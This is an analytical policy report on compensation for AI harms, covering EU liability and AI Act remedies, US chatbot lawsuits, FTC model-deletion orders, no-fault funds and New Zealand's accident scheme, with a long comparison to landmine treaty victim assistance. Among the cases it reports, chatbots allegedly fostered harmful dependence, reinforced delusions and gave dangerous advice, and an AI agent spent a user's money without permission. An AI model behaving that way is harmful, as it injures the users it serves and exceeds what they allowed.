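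The proposal had few powerful supporters. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that its committee on the internal market called the proposal premature and unnecessary and wanted colleagues to reject it. In February 2025, just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the text because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have influenced the decision but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that some lawmakers and governments tried to save it. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025.

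The argument resumed a year later. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist members called the withdrawal a mistake. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a law that also covers testing and development. She said that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative", and the manufacturer pays. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

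Kokalari's answer would be more convincing if the AI Act compensated anyone.

### What the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention offer

The AI Act of 2024 is mainly a safety law that sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them. It gives affected people a right to complain and a right to an explanation.

Article 85, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces product rules. It covers any "natural or legal person", which on its face includes public interest organisations, although the United Nations Working Group read the Act as excluding them. Authorities must take complaints into account in their supervision, but the article does not entitle complainants to a ruling on their case or to any money.

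Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Many systems that score job applicants and borrowers count as high-risk. The right would help the refused borrower find out what went wrong, and an explanation is often the precondition for claiming compensation, according to a manual from the Austrian Social Ministry. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the practical effect is likely to be modest, partly because the EU's data protection law already contains a similar right.

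Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set duties for them, but not the section on remedies. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

The postponement still weakens Article 86. The right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for deciding this for hiring, lending and similar uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. It is doubtful whether anyone can insist on an explanation before then. High-risk systems already in use on that date may be exempt for longer, because the Act will cover them only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs a scoring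 system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to give a refused borrower an explanation under Article 86.

In practice, the right to complain depends on market surveillance authorities, which governments had to name by August 2025. In July 2026, the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) still expected that process to go on for months or even years. The delay matters less for complaints about a chatbot that a company built on its own general-purpose model, because the July amendments put the EU's AI Office in charge of most such systems and let it act on a complaint. If the AI Office fines the company, the money goes into the EU budget.

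The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first international treaty on AI and human rights in May 2024. Articles 14 and 15 require states to make effective remedies available when AI systems violate human rights, and to ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. But Article 14 goes no further than a state's existing international obligations and its own legal system. It adds much less than the cluster munition treaty did for survivors, and has nothing like the detailed tasks in that treaty's Article 5.

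The convention is not in force. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026, and a Council of Europe leaflet from that summer lists 21 signatories and no other ratifications. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it takes effect three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three are from Council of Europe member states. Even if four more signatories ratified it before the end of December 2026, it could not bind anyone before April 2027.

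### The lawsuits over chatbots

Americans are already suing over AI harms without special rules. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and Google, after her fourteen-year-old son took his own life. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship. The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly by arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. She let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. Marek's lawyer would face a similar dispute over "information".

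In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The families presumably received money sooner than they would have through a trial. But no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death, and the May 2025 ruling remains preliminary. The best-known case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in August 2025, when the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued in San Francisco over his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product, much as Marek's company would blame him for ignoring his doctor.

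Governments then sued as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia did so in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Dozens of private suits were also pending by then.

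A state has investigators and lawyers, and it doesn't have an injured family's medical bills, so it can pursue a case that would exhaust the family. It can also sue over a pattern of conduct without tracing each injury to its cause. The sums can be very large. Eight states' suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). But the attorneys general are asking for financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Penalties normally go to the state, so a family that wants compensation will usually still need its own lawsuit.

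### Deleting the model

A court can also order a company to destroy an AI model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained several such orders, mostly through settlements. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 a federal court approved an order requiring WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete any models built with data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

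Deletion is meant to be a deterrent, because a company that could keep a valuable model after paying a fine for the data behind it would treat the fine as a cost of production. Deletion takes away the benefit and stops that model from doing further damage.

It does much less for someone already harmed. In December 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. Staff followed some of them, searched them or accused them in front of other people. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years and to delete the images and the models developed from them. None of this compensated the shoppers. WW paid $1.5 million, but as a civil penalty, which goes to the US Treasury and not to the children.

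Deletion can even hurt victims by destroying evidence. A borrower who wants her application reconsidered needs the bank to run it again with the right data, or at least to show how the old score came about. Marek needs the version of the chatbot he was talking to, because a newer one may behave differently. A court could avoid this problem by withdrawing the model from use and keeping a sealed copy until claims have ended. If the developer has let the public download the model, an order to delete it will not remove the copies on other people's computers.

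### Cost, delay and defendants out of reach

The strongest practical objection to liability is that claims are expensive. A claim like Marek's needs a lawyer, a psychiatrist and probably an expert on machine learning, who may together cost more than the compensation for a small injury. Defenders reply that victims can share the cost. The directive allows one person to act for several victims and does not affect group actions under other EU laws. Health insurers can also sue on a larger scale than any patient. These replies work well when a defect injures thousands of people in the same way, but less well when one person suffers an unusual injury.

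Liability cannot solve the problem of delay by itself. Marek needs a hospital bed in the week of his breakdown, and a contested case may take years. Defenders can reply that the directive does not affect national health systems or social security, so a Polish patient gets treatment during the case, but this relies on the state already providing the care. In a country with few public mental health services, a good claim against a rich company may be worth very little to the patient until the company pays.

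The new rules on evidence partly answer the objection that AI systems are opaque. But they help only people who are already in court, and someone who does not know that an AI system was involved will never get that far. The three-year limit is generous because it does not start until the victim knows, or should know, the relevant facts, but the ten-year limit runs from the product's launch regardless of what the victim knows. If a slightly defective medical system harms patients for a decade before anyone notices, many of the earliest victims will be too late to claim, except those whose injuries were slow to emerge.

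Foreign defendants are less of a problem for Europeans than they were for people injured by foreign armies. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer and the authorised representative are liable alongside it, and if there is neither, a company that handles storage and delivery can be. That last rule was clearly written for physical goods. A chatbot run from California and reached through a website may have no importer or delivery company, and a representative may have few assets. The directive also protects only people harmed by products on the EU market. A Kenyan user of the same chatbot would have to rely on Kenyan or American law.

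Liability fails if the company that owes damages is insolvent, and many AI companies are young firms with large losses. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can recover the full amount from any that still has money. If none does, an insurer might pay, but the directive does not oblige companies to insure. The EU will review the availability of product liability insurance as part of an evaluation due by December 2030. The directive merely allows governments to set up or use compensation schemes for victims who have nobody left to sue, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

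## The case for no-fault funds and general accident cover

Supporters of no-fault compensation think a victim should be able to go to a compensation scheme first, not only when she has nobody left to sue. They differ on how wide the scheme should be. Some want AI companies to pay into a fund for the people their products harm, much as vaccine makers and oil companies do. Others would help everyone with the same needs, whatever injured them. New Zealand has gone a long way in that direction for accidents.

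### The American vaccine fund

The US Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Vaccine makers pay a tax into a trust fund of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax is 75 cents on a flu vaccine and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The rate does not depend on a company's safety record.

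An injured person files a petition against the US health department in a federal court, where a specialist judge called a special master decides it. She generally has three years from the first symptom to file. The injury must have lasted more than six months, led to a hospital stay with surgery, or caused death. She cannot sue the manufacturer for more than a small sum until she has been through the programme. Even then, a 2011 Supreme Court ruling bars claims that the vaccine's design was defective.

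The petitioner doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, but the injury must be linked to the vaccine. The Vaccine Injury Table, an official list that pairs vaccines with injuries and time limits, often settles this. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a flu vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to pay unless it proves that something else probably did. For an injury outside the table, the petitioner must show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. Awards cover medical costs and lost earnings. Congress capped payments for pain and suffering and for a death at $250,000 each, and didn't link either cap to inflation.

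According to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the programme, people had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 2026. Of the 26,670 decided, 13,310 led to compensation and 13,360 to dismissal. The overall compensation rate of about half is a misleading guide to a new petitioner's chances, because nearly a third of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, after the court rejected test cases claiming that vaccines cause autism. From June 2024 to November 2025, about 85% of the 1,713 decided petitions ended in compensation (Pearlman, *Report from the Department of Justice*, 2025).

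A petition takes two to three years on average, which is slow for a no-fault scheme, and the two sides still argue about cause. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme pays petitioners' lawyers, usually even when the petition fails, so people without savings can afford to claim. But in the 2025 fiscal year, lawyers' fees and case costs made up about $64 million of the $207 million it spent.

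Americans injured by Covid-19 vaccines must use a different scheme and have fared far worse. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims by June 2026. Officials had decided 8,004 of them, denying 7,855 and paying 90. Claimants have only a year from vaccination to file, must pay their own lawyers, and cannot appeal to a court. Neither scheme requires proof of fault, yet the other now compensates most petitioners while the CICP has denied 98% of the claims it has decided, so a no-fault fund for AI could produce either result.

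### The oil pollution funds

When a tanker spills oil, its owner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must usually carry insurance. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which governments set up by treaty in the 1970s, pay losses above that limit. They also pay when the owner has no money or no insurer.

The levy falls on buyers of the oil who receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year. For 2025 the IOPC Funds (2025) set the general levy at about half a penny a tonne, so a refinery that received a million tonnes would pay roughly £5,500. Large spills bring an extra levy, such as the £15 million that contributors are paying towards a 2024 spill in Singapore. Under an agreement described in the Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*,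 shipowners and oil receivers must take steps to rebalance the burden if one side's share of what claims have cost passes 60%.

A fisher who claims from the IOPC Funds must show that oil from a tanker cost him income, but not that anyone was at fault. The funds do not pay for spills caused by war, and for damage to the sea itself they cover only the reasonable cost of restoring it. In the 34 states that have joined the top tier, total payments for one spill are capped at what the funds put at about £780 million. Elsewhere the cap is much lower. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, claims exceeded the cap then in force by so much that the fund at first paid claimants only 15% of their assessed losses.

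IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records £823 million in compensation for more than 150 incidents since 1978. The *Gulfstream*, an uninsured barge that sank off Tobago in February 2024, best shows what a fund can do. Nobody has established who owned the barge, so a lawsuit would have had no defendant, but by the end of 2025 the fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (US$6.5 million).

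A no-fault fund can also handle many small claims. When the *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippines in February 2023, the fund and the ship's insurer opened a joint claims office, which registered 40,842 claims, most of them from the fishing industry. By the end of 2025 the fund and insurer had made payments on 36,873 and rejected 3,503. Other cases have moved slowly. The *Prestige* file was still open 23 years after the sinking, and claimants had received payment on 19 of the 44 claims over a 2018 spill in Rotterdam.

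The system depends on governments reporting how much oil arrives, and 30 member governments were behind with their reports. The Dominican Republic was 26 years behind. If a government is at least two years behind, the fund withholds the money it owes that government after a spill, but still pays the country's fishers.

### Proposals for AI

The vaccine programme largely replaces lawsuits against manufacturers, whereas the oil funds supplement compensation from a shipowner who remains liable. Most proposals for AI are closer to the oil funds. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) bases its proposal on the schemes that repay savers when a bank fails. AI companies in each sector would have to pay into a fund in advance, with riskier companies paying more, and neither taxpayers nor users would contribute. The fund would compensate people whose lawsuits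 have little chance because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because the case would be too complex or expensive. Anyone who accepted the money would give up the right to sue.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi leave open which losses the fund should cover. One of their opening examples is a bank whose lending system unexpectedly discriminates, so a fund like theirs might help borrowers it refused, whom the EU's product liability rules leave out. Their paper also describes a narrower plan by the law professor Tracy Pearl for crashes involving driverless cars. Buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each car, and the fund would compensate injuries and deaths in full but would not cover property damage.

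*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. That loss is too small to sue over, but a similar failure could empty a bank account. Haykel suggests a trial scheme that would compensate people when a financial AI agent makes an unauthorised transaction above a minimum sum. A fixed schedule would set the payment for each kind of harm, so the victim would only have to show that a listed harm had occurred.

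Ha-Chi Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025) proposes that the state back no-fault compensation for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under official supervision and with some legal exemptions. The state helps to run these tests, so it should share the cost when they hurt someone. For AI harms that cross borders, Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers the nuclear industry's layered system, in which private insurers pay first, then a national fund, then governments together. Public backing is harder to justify for ordinary commercial AI, because taxpayers would bear the losses from products whose profits go to companies.

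Insurance is the other route. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) proposes it for AI systems that give legal advice. If a tenant missed a court deadline because a chatbot got the date wrong, an insurer would check that the error fell into a covered category, work out the loss and pay. Other scholars would make insurance compulsory for AI more generally. However, the market may be moving away from covering AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that insurers are adding more exclusions to their policies as losses from AI mount.

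A very large disaster is probably beyond any of these arrangements. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, says that one failure of an advanced model could do more damage than any insurer can cover. It uses this to argue for strict liability, but an insolvent company could not pay either, so victims would receive very little without public money.

### Would a fund make companies careless?

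Suppose again that a safer chatbot would cost its maker €2 million and prevent 100 injuries worth €5 million. Ten makers of equal size now share a flat levy. If one of them releases the safer version, claims on the fund fall by €5 million, but its own contribution falls by only €500,000. That company probably won't release the safer version, because it would spend €2 million to save €500,000.

Charging each company for the injuries its own products cause would restore the full €5 million saving, but the fund would then have to work out which product caused which injury, one of the disputes it was supposed to avoid. Haykel adds that nobody yet has the data to set such rates, and suggests a federal programme for reporting AI incidents to supply it. He also warns against making a fund voluntary, because the safest companies might leave rather than subsidise the others.

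Evidence from car insurance is mixed. Several American states have no-fault schemes in which drivers claim on their own policies after a crash. The economists Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found in 2001 that these schemes increased fatal accidents, while a study by David Loughran for the research institute RAND in the same year found no effect. Drivers also have a reason to be careful that a chatbot's maker lacks, since a crash may kill them, so the car studies may understate the risks of a fund for AI. The vaccine programme is not very reassuring either. Its flat tax probably does little harm because regulators examine vaccines before they go on sale, and most chatbots are not examined in this way.

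A better safeguard is a right of recovery, which the weapons treaties lack. It would let the fund pay first and bill the company afterwards. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund works this way when the polluter cannot or will not pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that insurance can settle who pays but should leave liability law to decide who was responsible. Under this arrangement Marek, the man whose chatbot told him to stop his medication, would get help within weeks, and the fund would have the money and experts for a long case against the company. The drawback is that the legal arguments about defects and causes return, though the victim no longer has to wait for them to end.

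### Capture by the industry

Companies that pay for a fund have an interest in who runs it and what it covers, and they may ask for something in return. Vaccine makers received substantial protection from lawsuits, and AI companies would like some as well. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (April 2026) described an Illinois bill that would shield a developer from some claims over disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A company that wants this protection might be willing to pay a modest levy for it.

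The risk depends a good deal on who makes the decisions. Oil companies finance the IOPC Funds, but member governments set the levies and approve the rules, and industry associations attend only as observers. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would house AI funds in the agencies that already regulate each sector and draw on industry expertise where appropriate. That is sensible, but it would bring the contributors close to the officials who decide which injuries count, at a time when few people outside the companies understand the technology well.

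### Disputes over who qualifies

An AI fund would need something like the Vaccine Injury Table, which would be hard to write for psychological harm, for example. Suppose that a million people use a chatbot heavily. Without it, 1,000 of them would be hospitalised with psychosis in a normal year, and the chatbot adds another 200. Nobody can tell which 200 these are, so each of the 1,200 patients has a one in six chance that the chatbot caused their illness. They would mostly fail in court for the same reason as the women whom the hiring tool rejected.

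If the table had an entry covering every heavy user admitted with psychosis, the fund would pay all 1,200. At €50,000 each, the total would be €60 million, of which €10 million would go to people the chatbot had harmed. The industry would call the rest waste and press for a narrower entry, perhaps one requiring messages in which the chatbot encouraged the delusion. This would save money, but it would exclude people who had deleted their chats, and claimants would need lawyers again.

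The other €50 million would go to people who were just as ill, so it is wasted only if the fund's purpose is to compensate people for harm the chatbot caused. If its purpose is to help people in need, the flaw is instead that it excludes patients with the same illness who never used a chatbot.

### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand stopped asking most of these questions about accidents in 1974. Its scheme grew out of a 1967 report by a commission under the judge Owen Woodhouse. *Accounting for ACC* (St John 2025) quotes Woodhouse's priorities, which were to prevent accidents first, rehabilitate the injured second and compensate them third. The weapons treaties have much the same priorities but apply them only to people injured by certain weapons.

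New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public body, covers anyone injured by accident in the country, at home, at work or on the road, as well as people injured by medical treatment. It pays for treatment and rehabilitation, and pays 80% of lost earnings, up to a maximum, to people who cannot work. In return, nobody can sue in New Zealand's courts for compensation for an injury that the scheme covers.

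If the delivery robot had hit the cyclist in Auckland, a doctor or hospital would have sent her claim to ACC, and nobody would have needed to know why the robot swerved or who built it. ACC takes an average of 0.88 days to decide whether to cover a simple claim, according to its *Third Quarterly Performance Report* (2026).

In New Zealand, employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies for accident cover, and taxpayers fund cover for people without jobs. Employers in dangerous trades pay more. These rules date from a time when most things that injured people there were owned by someone in the country. A Californian company whose chatbot or robot injures people in New Zealand, but which has no staff or vehicles there, pays no levy, and the ban on lawsuits protects it too. General cover therefore deters least when the product comes from abroad, as most AI products do in most countries. A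 government could fix this with a levy on AI services sold to its residents, although it is uncertain how much this would raise.

The scheme is also expensive. According to ACC's Megan Main, quoted in Inside Government (2026), ACC spends NZ$7 billion a year on two million injury claims, about NZ$2 billion more than it collects. People with minor injuries are staying on weekly payments longer, rehabilitation costs more, and court rulings have widened the cover. In January 2026 ACC published a plan to avoid a deficit, which RNZ's headline puts at $26 billion (*ACC's plan to avoid $26 billion deficit*, 2026). ACC's *Financial Condition Report 2025* (2025) finds no threat to payments in the short to medium term, because the scheme has large investments, but warns that the next generation may face much higher levies and taxes.

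### Accident, illness and disability

The scheme does not cover many AI harms. It pays for mental injury only when that results from a physical injury, certain crimes such as sexual assault, or a traumatic event at work. Marek's breakdown meets none of these conditions, so he would have to rely on the ordinary health service. The woman whom a bank wrongly refused a loan has no injury, so she would get nothing.

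Illness is also mostly outside the scheme, unless work or medical treatment caused it. A builder who cannot walk after falling from a roof receives 80% of his wages, while one who cannot walk after a stroke receives ordinary welfare benefits, which are usually lower and may depend on his wife's income. Woodhouse knew this line was hard to defend and expected that sickness might be covered later, but no government has extended the scheme to cover it.

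Disability advocates object to separating victims by the cause of their injuries. Two paralysed builders both need a wheelchair, a ramp and work they can do sitting down, whatever caused their paralysis. Separate services for each class of victim also divide disabled people into those who deserve generous help and those who do not. The disability convention makes no such distinction, and the weapons treaties' rule against favouring some victims reflects the same thinking. A special clinic for people harmed by chatbots would create the same division.

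This argument is stronger for services than for money. Marek should not get better therapy than the patient in the next bed. But if a company wrongly caused him to lose his job, compensating him for lost wages takes nothing from the other patient. A levy could pay for mental health services open to everyone, while victims kept their claims against the company. Relying on general services would still leave the problem that the cluster munition negotiators faced, which is that everyone may be neglected equally.

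General cover can also compensate people for losses that involve no wrong and no injury. If a company replaces its call centre staff with AI agents, it may have broken no law, but its former workers still need an income. Fortune (2026) reports that the US senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new tax on AI data centres, with some of the revenue going to displaced workers. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. Wyden's plan still has to separate workers displaced by technology from others who lost their jobs, which brings back a dispute about causes that a general unemployment benefit avoids.

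### Where the three views part

The treaty, liability and no-fault views disagree mainly on four points:

- Do legal duties produce help? The treaty view trusts governments to turn a duty into clinics, counsellors and jobs. Supporters of liability put more faith in a right that the victim can enforce in court. Supporters of a fund prefer a payment with fixed criteria, which may be easier to obtain than either.
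- Who should pay? Under the treaty view it is first the state where the victim lives, with aid from others. Under the liability view it is the company that caused the damage. A fund would charge the whole industry, careful companies included, and general cover would charge nearly everyone.
- Who has to find the victims? The treaties tell governments to look for them. Courts and funds mostly wait for claims, although a fund can open offices where people live, as the oil funds did in the Philippines.
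- Can anyone repair harm spread thinly over many people? A court usually needs a person who can prove a loss. A fund can presume the cause, but might spend more on processing claims than it pays out. Services can reach a whole community without a list of victims, but it is not clear what service would make up for a small loss of opportunity.

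## Whether treaty duties have produced services

The Mine Ban Treaty has bound its members since 1999 and the cluster munition treaty since 2010, long enough to check whether a duty to assist victims brings them any help. The fullest evidence comes from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a research project of ICBL-CMC, the campaign that pressed for both treaties. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes services in 2024 country by country, drawing on governments' reports, officials' answers to questionnaires and the records of aid agencies such as the ICRC. It covers changes such as clinics opening or closing, but does not estimate what share of survivors get the help they need.

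### Services in the affected countries

At least 40 States Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have responsibility for significant numbers of mine victims, up from 24 at the end of 2004. Burkina Faso, which has reported hundreds of casualties, is a recent addition.

Emergency care depends on local hospitals, and war has damaged many of them in the countries with the most new injuries. Health systems in Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Palestine, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen all suffered severe setbacks in 2024. In the Central African Republic, public hospitals treat mine victims for free but generally lack enough equipment and trained staff. The government can truthfully report that it provides free treatment, even though a victim who needs surgery may find nobody able to operate. In Afghanistan, the aid organisation EMERGENCY runs first-aid posts and an ambulance service for remote areas, but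 the Taliban authorities have limited women's access to health care and hindered the training of female health workers.

Rehabilitation shows the clearest gains. In Tajikistan, the World Health Organization (WHO) and ATscale, a partnership that promotes assistive technology, have opened "one-stop shops" in several districts, where someone who needs an artificial leg can be assessed, fitted, trained and followed up without travelling to a distant city. In Iraq, the health ministry now runs two of the three rehabilitation centres that the ICRC supports, though demand still exceeds supply. In Senegal, an association of mine victims has built and equipped its own centre, which also treats other amputees.

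Chad is at the other extreme. In 2024 it had two working rehabilitation centres, neither supported by the state, and survivors outside the capital, N'Djamena, had no access to rehabilitation. Mauritania's only centre is also in the capital, far from the contaminated land. Uganda's services remain extremely limited. Afghanistan lost services when the Taliban banned aid from Sweden, which forced a Swedish charity that had given thousands of people physiotherapy and orthopaedic aids to stop work. More patients then turned to the seven centres that the ICRC supports. The ICRC's rehabilitation programme there also provides jobs for people with disabilities, who make up 85% of its staff.

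Tajikistan did better than Chad, despite having a weaker legal duty, because the organizers of an international project chose to work there. Chad has joined both treaties, and so owes its cluster munition victims everything in Article 5. Tajikistan has joined only the Mine Ban Treaty, which has one sentence on assistance.

Psychological support was limited in most places in 2024. Croatia has a psychosocial centre in every county, and Iraq has sent mobile teams to rural areas, but services shrank in South Sudan. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Senegal and Uganda, survivors' own organisations provide peer support. Peer support costs little and many survivors may value it, but volunteers can't replace a psychiatrist for someone with severe trauma.

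Victims get help with work and income largely through government programmes that serve wider groups. Sri Lanka pays cash grants to people on low incomes, including mine victims who qualify. Zimbabwe reports offering mine victims cash transfers, vocational training and loans. In Afghanistan, war amputees said in 2025 that they had received no disability allowance since mid-2024.

### What the Lausanne plan measured

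Governments in the cluster munition treaty also assess themselves. In 2021 they adopted the Lausanne Action Plan, a programme for 2022 to 2026 with seven actions on victim assistance, and they prepared a review of it for a conference in September 2026. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) finds that twelve States Parties reported cluster munition victims. All twelve had named a focal point, and nine had a national action plan. In 2025, nine states said that victims took part in making policy, up from six in 2022. Nine also reported measures for social and economic inclusion, up from seven in earlier years, and eight reported training for people who work in victim assistance.

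Only one State Party included victims in its official delegation to the treaty's meetings. Survivors can still attend with campaign groups, but delegation members can influence what their government agrees to. That is why, as early as 2004, states in the Mine Ban Treaty encouraged one another to include survivors in their delegations.

All these indicators depend on governments' own reports. Bosnia and Herzegovina is one of the twelve states with a focal point, but ICBL-CMC found that it lacked a functioning body to coordinate assistance and that the availability of services had not changed significantly since 2022.

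Some of the progress may also reflect changes in reporting. According to the draft review, the number of states reporting a national information management system rose from zero to ten, which is every state that still has contaminated land. Germany is one of them, and it surely had records when the period began. Governments adopted new reporting forms in 2023, and these may explain much of the increase. The rise from six states to nine on victims' participation calls for similar caution.

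Governments acknowledge in the draft review that reporting mostly describes activities and contains little on the quality or long-term effect of the help. Under similar reporting on AI harms, a government could appear to do well by opening a complaints office and publishing a strategy, even if no wrong credit decision was ever reversed.

### Better plans without better access

The Monitor's 2026 report on cluster munitions found that governments had improved their policy frameworks for victim assistance, meaning the laws, plans and offices that Article 5 requires. But victims' access to services did not improve as a result, according to a summary of the report by Mines Action Canada, a campaign group.

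After ratifying the disability convention in 2025, South Sudan drafted a disability law and a plan to implement it. Physical rehabilitation services still declined because of distance, cost and a lack of money to expand them. Passing the law would not in itself remove these obstacles.

The office that writes the plan often doesn't run the services either. In many countries the focal point belongs to a mine action authority, which mainly clears land, while hospitals answer to the health ministry. Mauritania's mine action centre needed an agreement with the health ministry before assistive devices could be provided, and Serbia's signed one with the ministry for labour and social affairs only in December 2024. Charities run many of the clinics, and listing these in a national plan doesn't keep them open. In Somalia, for example, the rehabilitation centres belong to the Red Crescent, and the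 Norwegian Red Cross has paid for them for decades.

Outside events caused much of the shortfall in services. Mines Action Canada cites conflict, displacement, damaged health systems and cuts in aid. In Laos, the main long-term assistance project closed when the United States cut its funding. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid agency, reports that survivors still face barriers to health care, rehabilitation and work.

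Planning may still be useful, since a plan adopted in 2024 could hardly have produced enough trained physiotherapists by 2025, and the cuts might have hurt survivors more without plans. The Monitor's more positive report a year earlier found measurable improvements in the availability of services, as the CMC told governments in September 2025, although serious challenges remained. Availability does not guarantee access. A new workshop makes artificial limbs available, but a farmer who lives three days' travel away can get one only if someone pays her bus fare and looks after her children.

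### What governments agreed in Vientiane

States in the cluster munition treaty held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026) reports that the Lao prime minister, Sonexay Siphandone, opened it by calling for practical results, including stronger assistance for victims. KPL's *Laos Finalises Preparations for 3rd Review Conference of Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports that organisers expected three documents: a review of how governments had carried out the treaty, a new action plan and a political declaration.

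The conference strongly condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to the Cambodian official quoted in AKP's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). It also produced a new five-year plan. In *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026), the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, welcomed the plan's depth on those two subjects.

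The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026) is the best guide to what the new plan contains for victims, though negotiators may have changed it at the conference. The plan is not legally binding. The draft calls on affected states to give their focal point enough resources, write plans with measurable goals and deadlines, and link their data on victims to services. It also calls for rehabilitation outside the cities, peer support in the community, and government efforts to strengthen survivors' organisations.

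The draft's measures of success are less ambitious. Its indicator for medical care is the percentage of states that report providing emergency and long-term care. Most of the twelve affected states already reported this under the Lausanne plan, so the figure could stay high while care got worse. No indicator counts how many survivors received any assistance, although one counts how many survivors or survivors' organisations speak at the treaty's meetings. The share of amputees who get an artificial limb within six months would be harder to measure, but it would show whether the duty was working.

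Governments would also follow up other failures more firmly. Under the draft, if a state with a stockpile to destroy or land to clear gives no information on its progress for two years in a row, the treaty's president must raise the matter with it. The draft has no similar step for a state that stops reporting on victims. In theory, another government could use the treaty's clarification procedure to ask why, but the draft lists no such requests on any subject as of mid-2026.

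### What the treaties can take credit for

The treaties' effect on stockpiles is fairly easy to see. All 41 States Parties that had cluster munitions to destroy have destroyed them, a total of nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. It isn't clear that the cluster munition treaty caused all of this destruction, because 15 of the 41 finished before it bound them. Some of those may have been preparing to join, and others may have wanted to scrap old weapons anyway.

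Services are much harder to credit to a treaty, because governments that have not joined one also build hospitals. Measuring a treaty's effect requires an estimate of how survivors would have fared without it, and no proper comparison group exists to provide that estimate.

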